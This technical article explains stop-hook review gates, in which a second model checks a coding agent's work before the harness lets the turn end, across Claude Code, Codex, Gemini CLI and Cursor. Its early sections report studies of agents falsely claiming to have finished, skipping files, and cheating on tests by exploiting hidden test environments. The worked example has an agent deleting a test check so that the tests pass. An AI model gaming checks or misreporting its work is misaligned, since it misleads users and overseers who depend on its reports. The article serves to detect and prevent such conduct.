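# Stop-hook review gates: using a second model to check a coding agent before it may finish

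## What stop hooks are and why an agent's claim to be finished needs checking

A stop hook is a program that runs when an AI agent tries to end its turn. It can send the agent back to work, along with a reason that the agent uses as guidance for what to do next. A review gate is a stop hook that has another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, inspect the work, and uses that model's verdict to decide whether the agent may stop. Both are used mainly in software development with coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents.

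The model doing the task is the worker, and the model call that checks its output is the reviewer. The harness is the software that runs a model's tools, returns the results to the model and ends the turn. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its final reply.

### How an agent comes to stop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a harness runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message for the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model writes a message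 without requesting another tool, and the harness then returns control to the user.

Anthropic gives a small worked example in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other programs. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and this time all three pass. Then it writes one sentence saying that the bug is fixed, and the loop is over. (Anthropic counts every pass through the loop as a turn, which makes four here. By the wider definition above it is a single turn.)

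The loop itself doesn't check whether the bug is gone. The harness only looks for a tool call in the model's reply, and a reply without one ends the turn whether it announces a finished job, asks the user a question or gives up halfway. GitHub, whose Copilot agent works the same way, calls its own software "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an ordinary turn stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. Bolin writes of the same moment, "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete". So "finished" is the worker's own opinion. In the auth.ts example, that opinion rests on a test run and is probably right, but the loop would have ended the same way without the test.

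### How often the claim is wrong

The most direct measure comes from real working sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave developers about their work against the record of each agent's actions up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, and 69.3% of those overstated what the work had achieved.

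One of their cases shows that a false claim of completion can involve little outright fabrication. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request that needed the changes was tracking a branch in a contributor's own copy. Each step had worked, but the changes never reached the pull request. A hook that only reran the tests would have let the agent end its turn.

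The 37% figure is not a failure rate, because an unfaithful claim can be as slight as a wrong count of to-do files that the agent did create. The sessions also come from public repositories whose developers had opted into logging, and Yang and colleagues say their figure describes the sampled reports and does not estimate a rate for the whole collection.

Skipped work is easier to measure in a controlled setting. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built five tasks in which an agent has to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. All the files fit within every model's context window, so their length did not force the agent to skip any. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent through a tool. Even so, in 774 of 1,140 runs across twelve models (67.9%),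 the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of those 774 runs it claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in only 152 did it say that the review was incomplete. The more capable models in a family were no more likely to disclose the gap than the weaker ones.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. (Agents that admitted a partial review missed still more, but their users knew not to rely on it.) These rates come from demanding tasks, because Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to stress thoroughness after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They suggest, but have not tested, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, and that the longer a task is, the more work an agent saves by only claiming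 to have done it.

Sometimes the missing piece is a test. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) includes an error analysis of failed runs on command-line tasks, and in 12.9% of them the agent wrote its code and quit without checking it in any way. A larger group, 42.2%, passed tests that the agent had written for itself and silently skipped part of the instructions. (A language model did the sorting, guided by three researchers who had each read 20 of the runs.)

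*DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get the software behind research papers running, has a similar result. Of 181 failed runs, the agent ended 102 itself, and in 60 of these it reported success. Three of the five models had run a meaningful check before every failure they ended themselves. They had checked the wrong thing, used a weaker check than the benchmark's own, or overlooked a requirement, so an instruction to "test before you finish" would have changed little.

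Running the same agent again does not reliably expose such mistakes either. *Confident and Wrong*, a March 2026 study of coding agents, reports 19 tasks on which GPT-5 submitted a solution in all five runs and was wrong every time. The five patches for a task were far more similar to one another than patches for unrelated tasks were, so the agent was mostly repeating the same wrong fix.

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of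 any public model that METR had run on the same agent harness. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it excluded those runs. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The rate of cheating may not carry over to ordinary programming, because these evaluation tasks had hidden tests to find and, as METR notes, the wording of prompts can affect how much a model cheats. But the spread shows how much the number of tests passed can differ from the number of problems solved when nobody checks how the agent passed them.

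The rate of false completion varies widely with the kind of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted cases where an agent claimed success but the state of its environment showed otherwise. These made up 45–48% of failures in some customer-service simulations and 3% in a telecom one. In another benchmark, they made up 75.8% of failures among coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work. A check at the end can help more with kinds of work where this share is higher.

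### Where a check can sit

Anthropic defines a hook as a user-written command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its operation. A hook is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt because it runs regardless of what the model does. A worker told to run the linter after each edit may fail to do so, but a hook attached to the edit event always runs it.

Some hooks run before each action. In Anthropic's example, a script checks each proposed file edit and blocks it if the target is a protected file, such as the .env file where many projects keep passwords. Irreversible harm is best prevented at this point, because by the end of the turn the agent has already deleted the file or sent the request. But these hooks check one action at a time, so they can't catch omissions. In the file-review experiment, the agents' mistake was never opening certain files, so there was no tool call to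 intercept.

A stop hook runs when the worker tries to finish, so it can examine the combined result of the whole turn. Anthropic recommends one because agents can change files through shell commands. A hook tied to the editing tools will miss those changes, but a scan of the working directory at the end of the turn will find them.

Review of a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase, usually happens later still. By then the worker has reported to its user and ended its turn, so the findings go to a person or start a new piece of work. A stop hook returns the findings to the worker while it still has the task and its own reasoning in context. Because a stop-hook review happens earlier, it often covers unfinished work, whereas a pull request normally combines the changes from many turns into something meant to be complete.

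A stop hook usually runs at the end of a turn. According to Anthropic's guide, Stop hooks fire whenever Claude finishes responding, even if it has not completed a task; the end of a session is a separate event with its own hooks. A developer who exchanges ten messages with an agent may therefore trigger the hook ten times, including after a reply that only asked which database to use. The hook does not fire if the user interrupts the agent.

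Whoever writes the hook decides what it does at that moment. It may run a test suite without using a model. It may ask the worker to review its own work in the same conversation, which is a self-check. Or it may call a reviewer and act on the verdict, which makes it a review gate. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly distinguishes gates that reopen the agent's work for further checking from "independent review", in which a separate model starts in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the worker's earlier exchanges. A block occurs when a self-check or review gate refuses the stop and gives the worker a reason.

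### From longer runs to second opinions

Stop hooks were used to keep agents working before they were commonly used for reviews. The "Ralph Wiggum" plugin, in Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code, keeps an agent in a loop on its task when it would otherwise have stopped. This gives the agent more attempts, but no new information about what is wrong. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, credits the plugin as an inspiration for his own review-loop, which adds that information by blocking Claude when it tries to finish and having it get a review from Codex. The entry for *review-loop* (2026) in ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the repository to 21 February 2026.

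OpenAI followed on 30 March with an official plugin that lets Claude Code users call on Codex, according to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), an independent account from two weeks later. The plugin includes an optional review gate, in which Codex inspects the work before Claude may stop. (The account says "session exit", but the Stop event triggers the gate, so it runs at the end of a turn.) Anthropic then added a similar feature to Claude Code, the /goal command, which lets the user set a condition that must hold before the work may end. Anthropic describes the command as a wrapper around a stop hook, with a fresh model judging the condition instead of the one doing the work. Anthropic's documentation page is undated, but Inventive HQ, a third-party guide, dates the first Claude Code version with the command to 11 May 2026.

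## How a stop hook keeps an agent working

A stop hook runs between the worker's final reply and the end of the turn. If the hook returns a block, the harness adds the hook's reason to the conversation and queries the model again, much as it does after a tool call. A block therefore guarantees another reply from the worker, but not a repair. The worker may fix the fault, or it may write a second final message saying that nothing is wrong, and then the hook runs again.

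According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Claude Code user sets up a hook by naming an event in a settings file, along with a command to run when it occurs. Hooks on tool events accept filters, so that a code formatter, for example, runs only after file edits. Stop hooks can't be filtered this way. Claude Code silently ignores a "matcher" (the usual filter) on a Stop hook, and an "if" condition, which works only on tool events, keeps the hook from running at all. If a gate should skip some stops, such as replies that only ask the user a question, its script has to detect them.

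### What the hook receives

When the worker has written its final reply, Claude Code starts the hook's command and passes it a description of the moment in JSON, a text format for structured data. For the auth.ts example, the main fields would look like this:

```json
{
  "session_id": "7c1e",
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "transcript_path": "/home/ana/.claude/projects/shop/7c1e.jsonl",
  "hook_event_name": "Stop",
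  "stop_hook_active": false,
  "last_assistant_message": "The bug in auth.ts is fixed.",
  "background_tasks": [],
  "session_crons": []
}
```

The field last_assistant_message holds the worker's final reply, which is the claim a review gate has to check. The transcript at transcript_path records the whole conversation, but on some versions of Claude Code it may not yet include the final message when the hook runs. Anthropic therefore advises using last_assistant_message in hooks that act on the finished turn.

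Two other fields help a hook distinguish a worker that has finished from one that is only waiting. `background_tasks` lists work still in progress, such as shell commands and subagents (separate agents to which the worker has delegated part of the job). `session_crons` lists scheduled prompts that will wake the session later. If a subagent is still writing code, a review would inspect unfinished code. But an entry in `background_tasks` doesn't prove that the worker is waiting. Anthropic's example includes a shell command that follows a log file and runs until someone ends it. A gate that postponed its review whenever the list had an entry might never review anything in that session.

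The input contains neither the user's request nor a list of changed files, so a gate that needs them has to read the request from the transcript and find the changes in the working directory, for instance with git. The remaining field, stop_hook_active, is true when Claude Code is already continuing because of a stop hook. It exists to prevent endless loops.

### What the hook can return

If the hook exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the turn ends. (An exit code is the number a program returns to whatever started it, and 0 conventionally means success.) The "decision" field accepts only the value "block", so the hook lets the worker stop by leaving the field out.

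To block, the hook exits with code 0 and prints a JSON object with the decision and a reason:

```json
{"decision": "block", "reason": "The test for expired tokens still fails."}
```

The reason is compulsory, and because it serves as the worker's next instruction, a vague one gives the worker little to act on.

A script can also block without JSON by exiting with code 2. Claude Code then sends the worker whatever the script wrote to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. If the script exits with code 2 and also prints a JSON block, Claude Code uses the reason from the JSON.

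Exit code 1 is the conventional Unix code for failure, but it doesn't block. Claude Code treats every code other than 0 and 2 as an error in the hook and lets the worker stop, unless the script also printed a valid JSON decision. Test runners commonly exit with 1 when a test fails, so a Stop hook whose whole command is "npm test" would let the turn end despite the failure. The command needs a wrapper that turns the failure into a 2. Even exit code 2 doesn't block if the Stop hook prints nothing to standard output and reports a missing file on standard error.

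Since June 2026, a Stop hook has had another way to keep the worker going. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) reports that version 2.1.163 let Stop hooks return a field called additionalContext, which passes feedback to Claude without marking it as a hook error. The field continues the turn just as a block does and falls under the same loop protections, but the user sees the text labeled as hook feedback in the transcript, with no error notification.

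This route also has a length limit: Claude Code saves text over 10,000 characters to a file and gives the worker the file's path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters. It does not ask the worker to open the file, so a long review should put its most serious findings first. Anthropic also recommends writing such text as statements of fact, because text that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (instructions an outsider has smuggled into the conversation). Claude may then show the findings to the user instead of acting on them.

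A hook can also stop Claude entirely by returning `"continue": false`. This overrides any block, and the user sees a message that the hook supplies.

Claude Code runs hooks on the same event in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, each hook runs to completion before Claude Code combines the results. A team that registers its test suite and its review gate as separate Stop hooks will therefore pay for a review even when the tests fail. To avoid this, the team needs one script that runs the tests first and starts the review only if they pass.

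### Limits on repeated blocks

If a hook blocks on a condition that the worker can't satisfy, the turn may never end. The blog post *claude code stop hook cap* describes such a case, in which a team's gate could be bypassed by writing a particular file. The gate compared that file's modification time with those of other files. Sometimes the gate had just refreshed one of those files, so a bypass file written moments earlier looked out of date. The gate kept blocking and the assistant kept retrying. The team had added three rules to its project memory solely for recovering from this failure.

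The first protection is the stop_hook_active field. Anthropic's guide gives a short script that reads the field and exits at once if the value is true, so the hook can block only once per turn. This prevents a loop but works poorly for a review gate. When the worker has received the findings, made its repair and tried to stop again, the hook lets it through without examining the repair, so a wrong or incomplete repair goes undetected.

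The second protection is a cap in Claude Code. After stop hooks have sent the worker back eight times in a row, Claude Code ignores the next block and lets the turn end with a warning. Users can raise the cap with the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP. Matins (2026), a briefing on changes to developer tools, reported the cap in mid-May.

The count of blocks, which is capped at eight, goes back to zero every time Claude calls a tool. If a worker answers each block with text alone, the ninth block has no effect and the turn ends. If it edits a file after each block, the edit is a tool call and resets the count before the worker tries to stop again, so the worker may never reach the cap. Anthropic does not spell this out, and it is an inference from the wording of the rule. It matters for review gates because a worker that acts on a review will nearly always use tools to do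 so. The cap therefore ends the turns of workers that have stopped using tools, but a gate can keep a busy worker going, with another review to pay for in each round.

The reset probably exists because a fixed limit would cut off hooks like the Ralph Wiggum plugin while the agent was still making progress.

The blog post calls the cap a welcome "kill switch" for its runaway gate, but under the current rule the cap might not have helped. One of the team's recovery rules was to touch the bypass file again before retrying, and doing so through a shell command resets the count. The release note quoted in the post and Matins both mention only eight consecutive blocks, so readers who know the cap from those early descriptions may think it is stricter than it is.

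### Turns that end without the hook, and parallel events

Like a user interruption, an error from the model's API ends the turn without the Stop event, for example when the account has reached its rate limit or the reply has exceeded the maximum length. Claude Code then fires a different event, StopFailure, whose hooks can log the problem or send an alert but can't make the agent continue.

Edits that the worker made before an interruption stay on disk unreviewed. The gate runs again at the next normal stop. It will catch those edits if it compares the working directory with the last state that passed review, but it will miss them if it checks only the latest turn's changes.

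Subagents have their own event, SubagentStop. It accepts the same answers as Stop, but the reason for a block goes to the subagent instead of the main worker. Unlike Stop, it can filter by agent type. This is useful because Claude Code runs internal agents for some of its own features, such as suggesting prompts, and without a filter the gate would start a review each time one of them finished.

A SubagentStop gate also can't rely on the last_assistant_message field to contain the subagent's report. Since version 2.1.271, some subagents deliver their report through a special tool before they stop, and the field then holds only closing remarks, if any. In that case, the gate needs a hook on the tool call to review the report.

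Claude Code can also check work in smaller pieces than a turn. The TaskCompleted hook fires when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed, or when a member of an agent team (several agents working together) finishes its turn with tasks still in progress. The hook's input includes the task's subject and sometimes a longer description. The reviewer can therefore test one specific claim, whereas a reviewer called by a Stop hook has to judge everything the worker did since the user's last message.

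Anthropic's example for this event runs the test suite and keeps the task open if a test fails. A similar event, TeammateIdle, fires when a team member is about to go idle. Hooks for both events block by exiting with code 2, not by returning a JSON decision, so a script copied from a Stop hook may need changes before it can block either event.

### Stop events in other harnesses

OpenAI's Codex has a Stop event that closely resembles Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists the same stop_hook_active and last_assistant_message fields, the same JSON block and the same use of exit code 2. OpenAI also explains that Codex turns the reason into a new prompt that acts as if the user had sent it. The worker therefore has reason to give a reviewer's finding the same weight as a user's request.

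In Codex, a Stop hook that exits with 0 may print only JSON, whereas Claude Code also allows plain text. Unlike Claude Code, Codex also skips any hook whose definition is new or has changed until the user has reviewed and trusted it (administrators' managed hooks are exempt), so editing a gate's settings can stop it from running.

OpenAI's page doesn't list a limit on repeated blocks. Codex used to ignore a second block in the same turn to avoid an infinite loop. A March 2026 code change, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, removed that rule, and Codex now ignores a block only if it comes without a prompt for the worker.

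Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, calls its stop-hook event AfterAgent. Google's *Hooks reference* describes its main use as checking the response and retrying automatically. The hook receives the user's original request and the final reply, so the script doesn't have to search the transcript for them. To reject the reply, the hook returns "deny" with a reason, which Gemini CLI sends to the agent as a new prompt. The hook can also have Gemini CLI clear the conversation history if the earlier attempts would mislead the agent.

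Google states no cap either. *fix(hooks): propagate stopHookActive in AfterAgent retry path (#20426)* (Aarchi-07, 2026) reported that Gemini CLI never set the warning field, stop_hook_active, to true on retries. Hooks that relied on the field to stop denying therefore kept denying forever. Google's project merged the fix on 6 March 2026.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also runs hooks as separate programs that exchange JSON with it, according to Cursor's *Hooks*. In an example from a support reply in the forum thread *Stop hook followup_message not captured on Windows*, the stop hook's script receives a status and a number called loop_count, then returns a followup_message. Cursor submits that message as a user turn, according to a user's post, *Let a `stop` hook run end-of-turn work*, which also mentions a loop_limit setting of 1.

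Cursor users have also had trouble with the missing list of changed files. The feature request *Hooks: expose conversation/turn edited-file lists on stop* points out that comparing the working directory with the last commit mixes in changes from unrelated chats. The same mixing would affect a gate in any harness if several agents share one directory.

| Harness | Event | How the hook keeps the agent working | Sign of an earlier continuation | Limit on repeated blocks |
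| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Stop | block with a reason, additionalContext, or exit code 2 | stop_hook_active | eight in a row without a tool call |
| Codex | Stop | block with a reason, or exit code 2 | stop_hook_active | none stated |
| Gemini CLI | AfterAgent | deny with a reason, or exit code 2 | stop_hook_active | none stated |
| Cursor | stop | followup_message | loop_count | loop_limit setting |

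GitHub's Copilot CLI has an equivalent called agentStop, which can block and force the agent to continue, according to GitHub's *cli hooks reference*. The basic mechanism is much the same across harnesses, but the protection against endless rounds differs, so a gate moved between harnesses should include its own.

### A gate with its own limit

The following sketch is for Claude Code. It allows at most three blocks in a turn. This limit is arbitrary, and the sketch assumes the review always returns a usable verdict.

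```text
MAX_BLOCKS = 3

when the Stop event fires with input:
    counter = a file named after input.session_id

    if input.stop_hook_active is false:
        set counter to 0                  # first attempt to stop in this turn

    if input.background_tasks includes a running subagent:
        exit 0                            # waiting, so review later

    findings = review(changes in input.cwd, input.last_assistant_message)

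    if findings is empty:
        exit 0                            # no output, so the turn ends

    if counter >= MAX_BLOCKS:
        print {"systemMessage": "Review still reports: " + findings}
        exit 0                            # the turn ends and the user is warned

    add 1 to counter
    print {"decision": "block", "reason": findings}
    exit 0
```

The script uses stop_hook_active only to detect a new turn. Anthropic's short script exits when the field is true, but this one continues, so it reviews every repair, including the last. After three blocks, it lets the worker stop but shows the user any remaining findings as a warning. Otherwise the user would see only the worker's claim that everything is done.

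Suppose a user asks the worker to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The worker edits the source file, but also deletes a check for expired tokens from the test file. It runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the bug is fixed. The Stop event fires with stop_hook_active set to false, so the script sets its counter to 0. No subagent is running. The reviewer reports the deleted check. Since the counter is below three, the script raises it to 1 and prints a block with the instruction to restore the check and make auth.ts pass it.

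Claude Code passes this reason to the worker, which restores the check, corrects auth.ts and runs the tests again. Each step is a tool call that resets Claude Code's own count to zero, but the script's counter stays at 1. The worker writes a new final message and the event fires again, this time with stop_hook_active set to true, so the script doesn't change its counter. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the new changes. The script exits with 0 and prints nothing, and the turn ends after one block and two reviews.

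If the reviewer had kept finding faults, the script would have blocked the second and third attempts too, then let the worker stop on the fourth and shown the user the remaining faults. The script uses `stop_hook_active` to tell the first attempt from later ones. With the bug that Gemini CLI had, it would have treated every attempt as the first, reset its counter each time, and never reached the limit. Codex gives each turn a `turn_id`, so a script for Codex can name its counter file after that ID instead of relying on `stop_hook_active`.

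## How the second model is called and gives its verdict

In the previous section's sketch, one function did the whole review. It took the changes and the worker's final message and returned findings. Whoever writes that function must decide what the reviewer can see, what it may do and what form its answer takes. Existing gates differ widely in these respects, and some leave much more to the worker than others.

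### What the reviewer can see

In the auth.ts example, the worker made the tests pass partly by deleting a check for expired tokens from the test file. A reviewer that receives only the final message, "The bug in auth.ts is fixed," has nothing to compare it with. It can catch a message in which the worker admits to unfinished work, such as by promising to run the tests later, but it will pass a confident false report. In PolyArch's *Humanize*, a review plugin for Claude Code, Codex reads Claude's summaries while Claude carries out a plan, then checks the quality of the code in a second phase. Codex may therefore miss a fault that the summaries leave out until that second phase.

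Without the user's request, the reviewer can judge whether a change is well made, but not whether it is what the user wanted or whether part of the job is missing.

A diff lists the lines the worker added and removed, so it would show the deleted check. It leaves out code the worker didn't touch, such as another module that relies on a function whose behaviour changed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained its own code reviewer. They note that most earlier attempts supplied only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. This gives the fastest review, but it often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase. They got a stronger reviewer by letting it read the repository and run code.

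A reviewer with access to the live files still needs the diff. The files show only their current state, so the reviewer can't tell whether a test file has lost a check or never had it. The files may also change during the review if another agent is working in the same directory. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of 2026 lecture slides, therefore recommends giving the reviewer both a recorded copy of the diff, which preserves exactly what it judged, and read-only access to the current files for context. The diff in the slides covers committed and uncommitted changes since a chosen starting point, as well as new files, so a worker can't empty it by committing its changes just before stopping.

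The transcript records the commands the worker ran and what they returned, so it is the best evidence of work the worker skipped. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. A reviewer could detect this from the list of tool calls but not from a diff.

The disadvantage of a transcript is that it also contains the worker's explanation of its own work. The UT Austin slides warn that this explanation can anchor the check, meaning the reviewer starts from the worker's diagnosis and looks for reasons to agree. They recommend giving a fresh reviewer only the change and the code. The slides are teaching material and offer no measurements to support this advice.

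It also works better for some faults than for others. Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, has a built-in reviewer whose main job is to compare what Claude claimed with what Claude did, so it needs to see those claims. According to Anthropic, it reads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran. It can find a result Claude reported as computed when nothing ran, or a planned step Claude never completed. It doesn't repeat any analysis or judge whether the method was right for the research question.

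Some faults don't appear in any of these inputs. When the agent in Yang and colleagues' case pushed to the wrong branch, the transcript would have shown a successful push. A reviewer would have had to look up which branch the pull request took its changes from to find the fault.

### What the reviewer may do

A reviewer without tools can judge only the text it receives. With tools for reading and searching files, it can investigate a suspicion, and with a shell it can run the tests or query the pull request. A shell also lets the reviewer alter the work it is supposed to judge. The UT Austin slides let only the worker write, and treat a reviewer that silently repairs whatever it dislikes as a mistake. Such a repair would leave the worker with an outdated picture of the code, and nobody would have reviewed the change.

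Telling the reviewer not to edit is weaker than restricting its tools. In *lanes*, a Claude Code plugin by the developer surim0n, a hook restricts the reviewer's shell commands to reading the git history and the plugin's own reports. The reviewer still gets test results, because a script runs the agreed test command and puts the output in a report. This is sensible, since running a test takes no judgement and a script will do it every time.

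*claude-review-loop* (Husain, writing as hamelsmu, 2026) has a much looser default. The plugin starts the Codex reviewer with a flag that turns off both its approval prompts and its sandbox (the restricted environment that limits what an agent can access). Users can choose a safer setting, workspace-write, but it still lets Codex change files in the project. The plugin can't simply switch to read-only access, because Codex has to save its findings in a file there.

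### What the reviewer returns

A hook is an ordinary program, so the second model must answer in a form the hook can act on without interpreting prose. The simplest form is yes or no, with a reason for a no. A review such as "mostly fine, apart from the error handling" may be useful to a person, but no program can reliably turn it into a decision. Each gate therefore prescribes a fixed format and needs a rule for answers that don't follow it.

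A reviewer that answers only yes or no also decides how serious a fault must be to hold up the worker, but if it returns a list of findings with severities, the developer can set that threshold in the hook. The UT Austin slides define such a format, in which every finding has a number, a location, a required action, a class and a severity. The class is "premise" if the requested goal or an assumption is wrong, "quality" if the work contains a concrete defect, and "tooling" if the problem lies outside the worker's files. A "blocker" must be resolved before anyone accepts the work, an "improve" needs a change, an investigation or evidence in reply, and a "nit" needs only an acknowledgment.

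In the slides' example, a program mixes up different customers' cached data because it stores the data by user ID alone, and two customers can each have a user 7. The reviewer marks this as a quality blocker, names the two lines at fault, and requires a new key and a test. If it had found that the user's request was itself unsafe, it would have classed the blocker as "premise". This distinction is useful in a gate because the worker can't fix a bad request, so a person has to decide.

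The worker must answer every finding exactly once, saying whether it is addressing, pushing back on, investigating or acknowledging it. A program can compare the finding numbers and reject a reply that skips a finding or invents one. It can't determine whether the reply is right, so the reviewer checks the worker's evidence in the next round. In the same example, the reviewer claims that no test covers two customers with the same user ID, and the worker points to an existing test that does.

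The instructions also affect how much the reviewer reports. Trębacz and colleagues could steer their reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or to share as many findings as possible. If any finding blocks the stop, the second instruction will hold up the worker far more often.

### Prompt hooks and /goal

The gates that follow are described mostly in their developers' own documentation, which covers how they are meant to work and includes no tests of how well they do. The simplest is Claude Code's prompt hook, which needs no script. According to Anthropic, the developer sets the hook's type to "prompt" and writes an instruction:

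```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "Stop": [{
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "prompt",
        "prompt": "Has the agent finished every task? $ARGUMENTS"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

When the worker tries to stop, Claude Code replaces $ARGUMENTS with the hook's input, the JSON object described in the previous section, and makes one call to a Claude model. By default this is the model that Claude Code uses for its background jobs, and the hook's "model" field can select another. The model has 30 seconds, unless the developer changes the limit, to return an object such as this:

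```json
{"ok": false, "reason": "The tests for expired tokens have not been run."}
```

A false "ok" blocks the agent from finishing. If the model decides that the condition can never be met, it can add "impossible": true, and Claude Code then lets the turn end. A command hook has no such field, so a script needs its own check for conditions that can't be met.

According to Anthropic, the model receives the developer's prompt and the hook's input. The hook's input includes the transcript's file path but not its text, and a model without tools can't open the file. Going by that description, the hook above would have to judge whether every task is finished without knowing what the tasks were. Anthropic recommends prompt hooks for cases where the input alone is enough to decide.

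The /goal command works better in this respect, although it is built on the same kind of hook. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn, and the model answers that the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether an ordinary prompt hook also gets the conversation, so developers who depend on this should test it.

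The model behind /goal can't run commands or open files either. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works because the worker runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to name the check that will prove the condition, such as "npm test" exiting with 0, and to state anything that must not change along the way.

That last piece of advice matters in the auth.ts example. If the goal were only that the tests pass, the worker could delete the check for expired tokens, run the remaining tests and still meet the goal. Forbidding the removal of tests as well would prompt the evaluating model to look for the deletion, which it could find in the conversation. /goal checks only the condition the user wrote down, so it is a poor substitute for a general code review.

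Users can also write a limit into the condition, such as "stop after 20 turns". The model judges this from the conversation too, so the limit is less strictly enforced than one set by a counter in a script.

While a subagent or background command is running, /goal postpones its evaluation. After 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts the worker to read the output of the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck, so that a command that never ends doesn't postpone the evaluation forever.

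### Agent hooks

An agent hook has the same purpose as a prompt hook but starts a subagent, which can read and search files before it answers. The subagent receives the developer's prompt and the hook's input, can use tools for up to 50 rounds, and returns ok or not ok with a reason. Anthropic's reason for using a subagent is that it can compare the final message with the code. The subagent should also be able to open the transcript at the path in its input, if the prompt tells it to.

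Anthropic's two descriptions of the agent hook's tools don't quite match. The reference mentions tools "like Read, Grep, and Glob", which only read and search, while the guide recommends agent hooks for inspecting files or running commands. Both include a hook that verifies that the tests pass. For certainty, it is better to run the tests from a command hook, where the exit code shows whether they passed. The agent hook's default time limit of 60 seconds is another reason to do this, because many test suites take longer.

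An agent hook can't return "impossible", so if its condition can't be met, the hook keeps blocking until one of the limits on repeated blocks applies. Anthropic still labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production work.

Both kinds of hook call a Claude model, so the reviewer in Claude Code normally comes from the same model family as the worker and may be the same model. This also applies to the "fresh" model behind /goal and to Anthropic's security plugin. The plugin's end-of-turn review is a separate Claude call that starts from the diff in a fresh context. The plugin sends the findings to the worker as instructions but never blocks a write or a commit. Anthropic's *Security Guidance*, the plugin's official listing, reports 241,800 installs.

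To bring in another company's model, a developer can write a command hook that calls it, or use an HTTP hook, which sends the same input to a web server and reads the decision from the reply.

### The gate in OpenAI's Codex plugin

OpenAI's plugin takes the first of these routes. Once a user turns on the gate, the Stop hook itself starts Codex and waits for the answer, so the worker does not decide whether a review happens. The README for *codex-plugin-cc* describes this as a targeted review "based on Claude's response". Codex runs in the same checkout of the repository as Claude, so it can inspect the files.

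According to the independent account, also titled *codex-plugin-cc*, Codex begins its answer with `ALLOW:` or `BLOCK:`, and the hook reads that prefix. After `BLOCK:`, the worker receives the issues Codex found. The hook gives the review 15 minutes, thirty times the default for a prompt hook, which suggests that OpenAI expects the reviewer to do much more work than a prompt hook does.

According to the account, the plugin's separate review commands send Codex small diffs in full. For a large diff, they send a summary and Codex reads the files itself. If there are no uncommitted changes, they compare the branch with the project's main branch, so a worker can't avoid review by committing. The account doesn't specify whether the gate gathers changes the same way.

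The plugin takes the reviewing model from the user's Codex settings, but a project can specify a different one, such as a smaller and cheaper model. After a review, the user can open it as a Codex session to see how Codex reached its verdict or to continue the work there. OpenAI warns that the gate can start a long loop between Claude and Codex and quickly use up the user's allowance. It recommends using the gate only in sessions that someone is watching.

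### Husain's review-loop

In review-loop, the worker calls the reviewer at the hook's instruction. The user begins a task with the command /review-loop, and the worker carries it out. When the worker first tries to stop, the hook writes a script and a prompt for Codex, blocks the stop, and tells the worker to run the script. Codex then starts up to four subagents. One reviews the diff and another reviews the whole project. The other two run only in suitable projects, where one checks code written for the Next.js web framework and the other tries out the interface in a browser. Codex removes duplicate findings and saves a single review, and the worker reads it and deals with the items it agrees with.

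The worker runs the script through its own shell tool, so the user can follow the review as it happens. The hook needs only a moment to write its files, and its time limit is 30 seconds.

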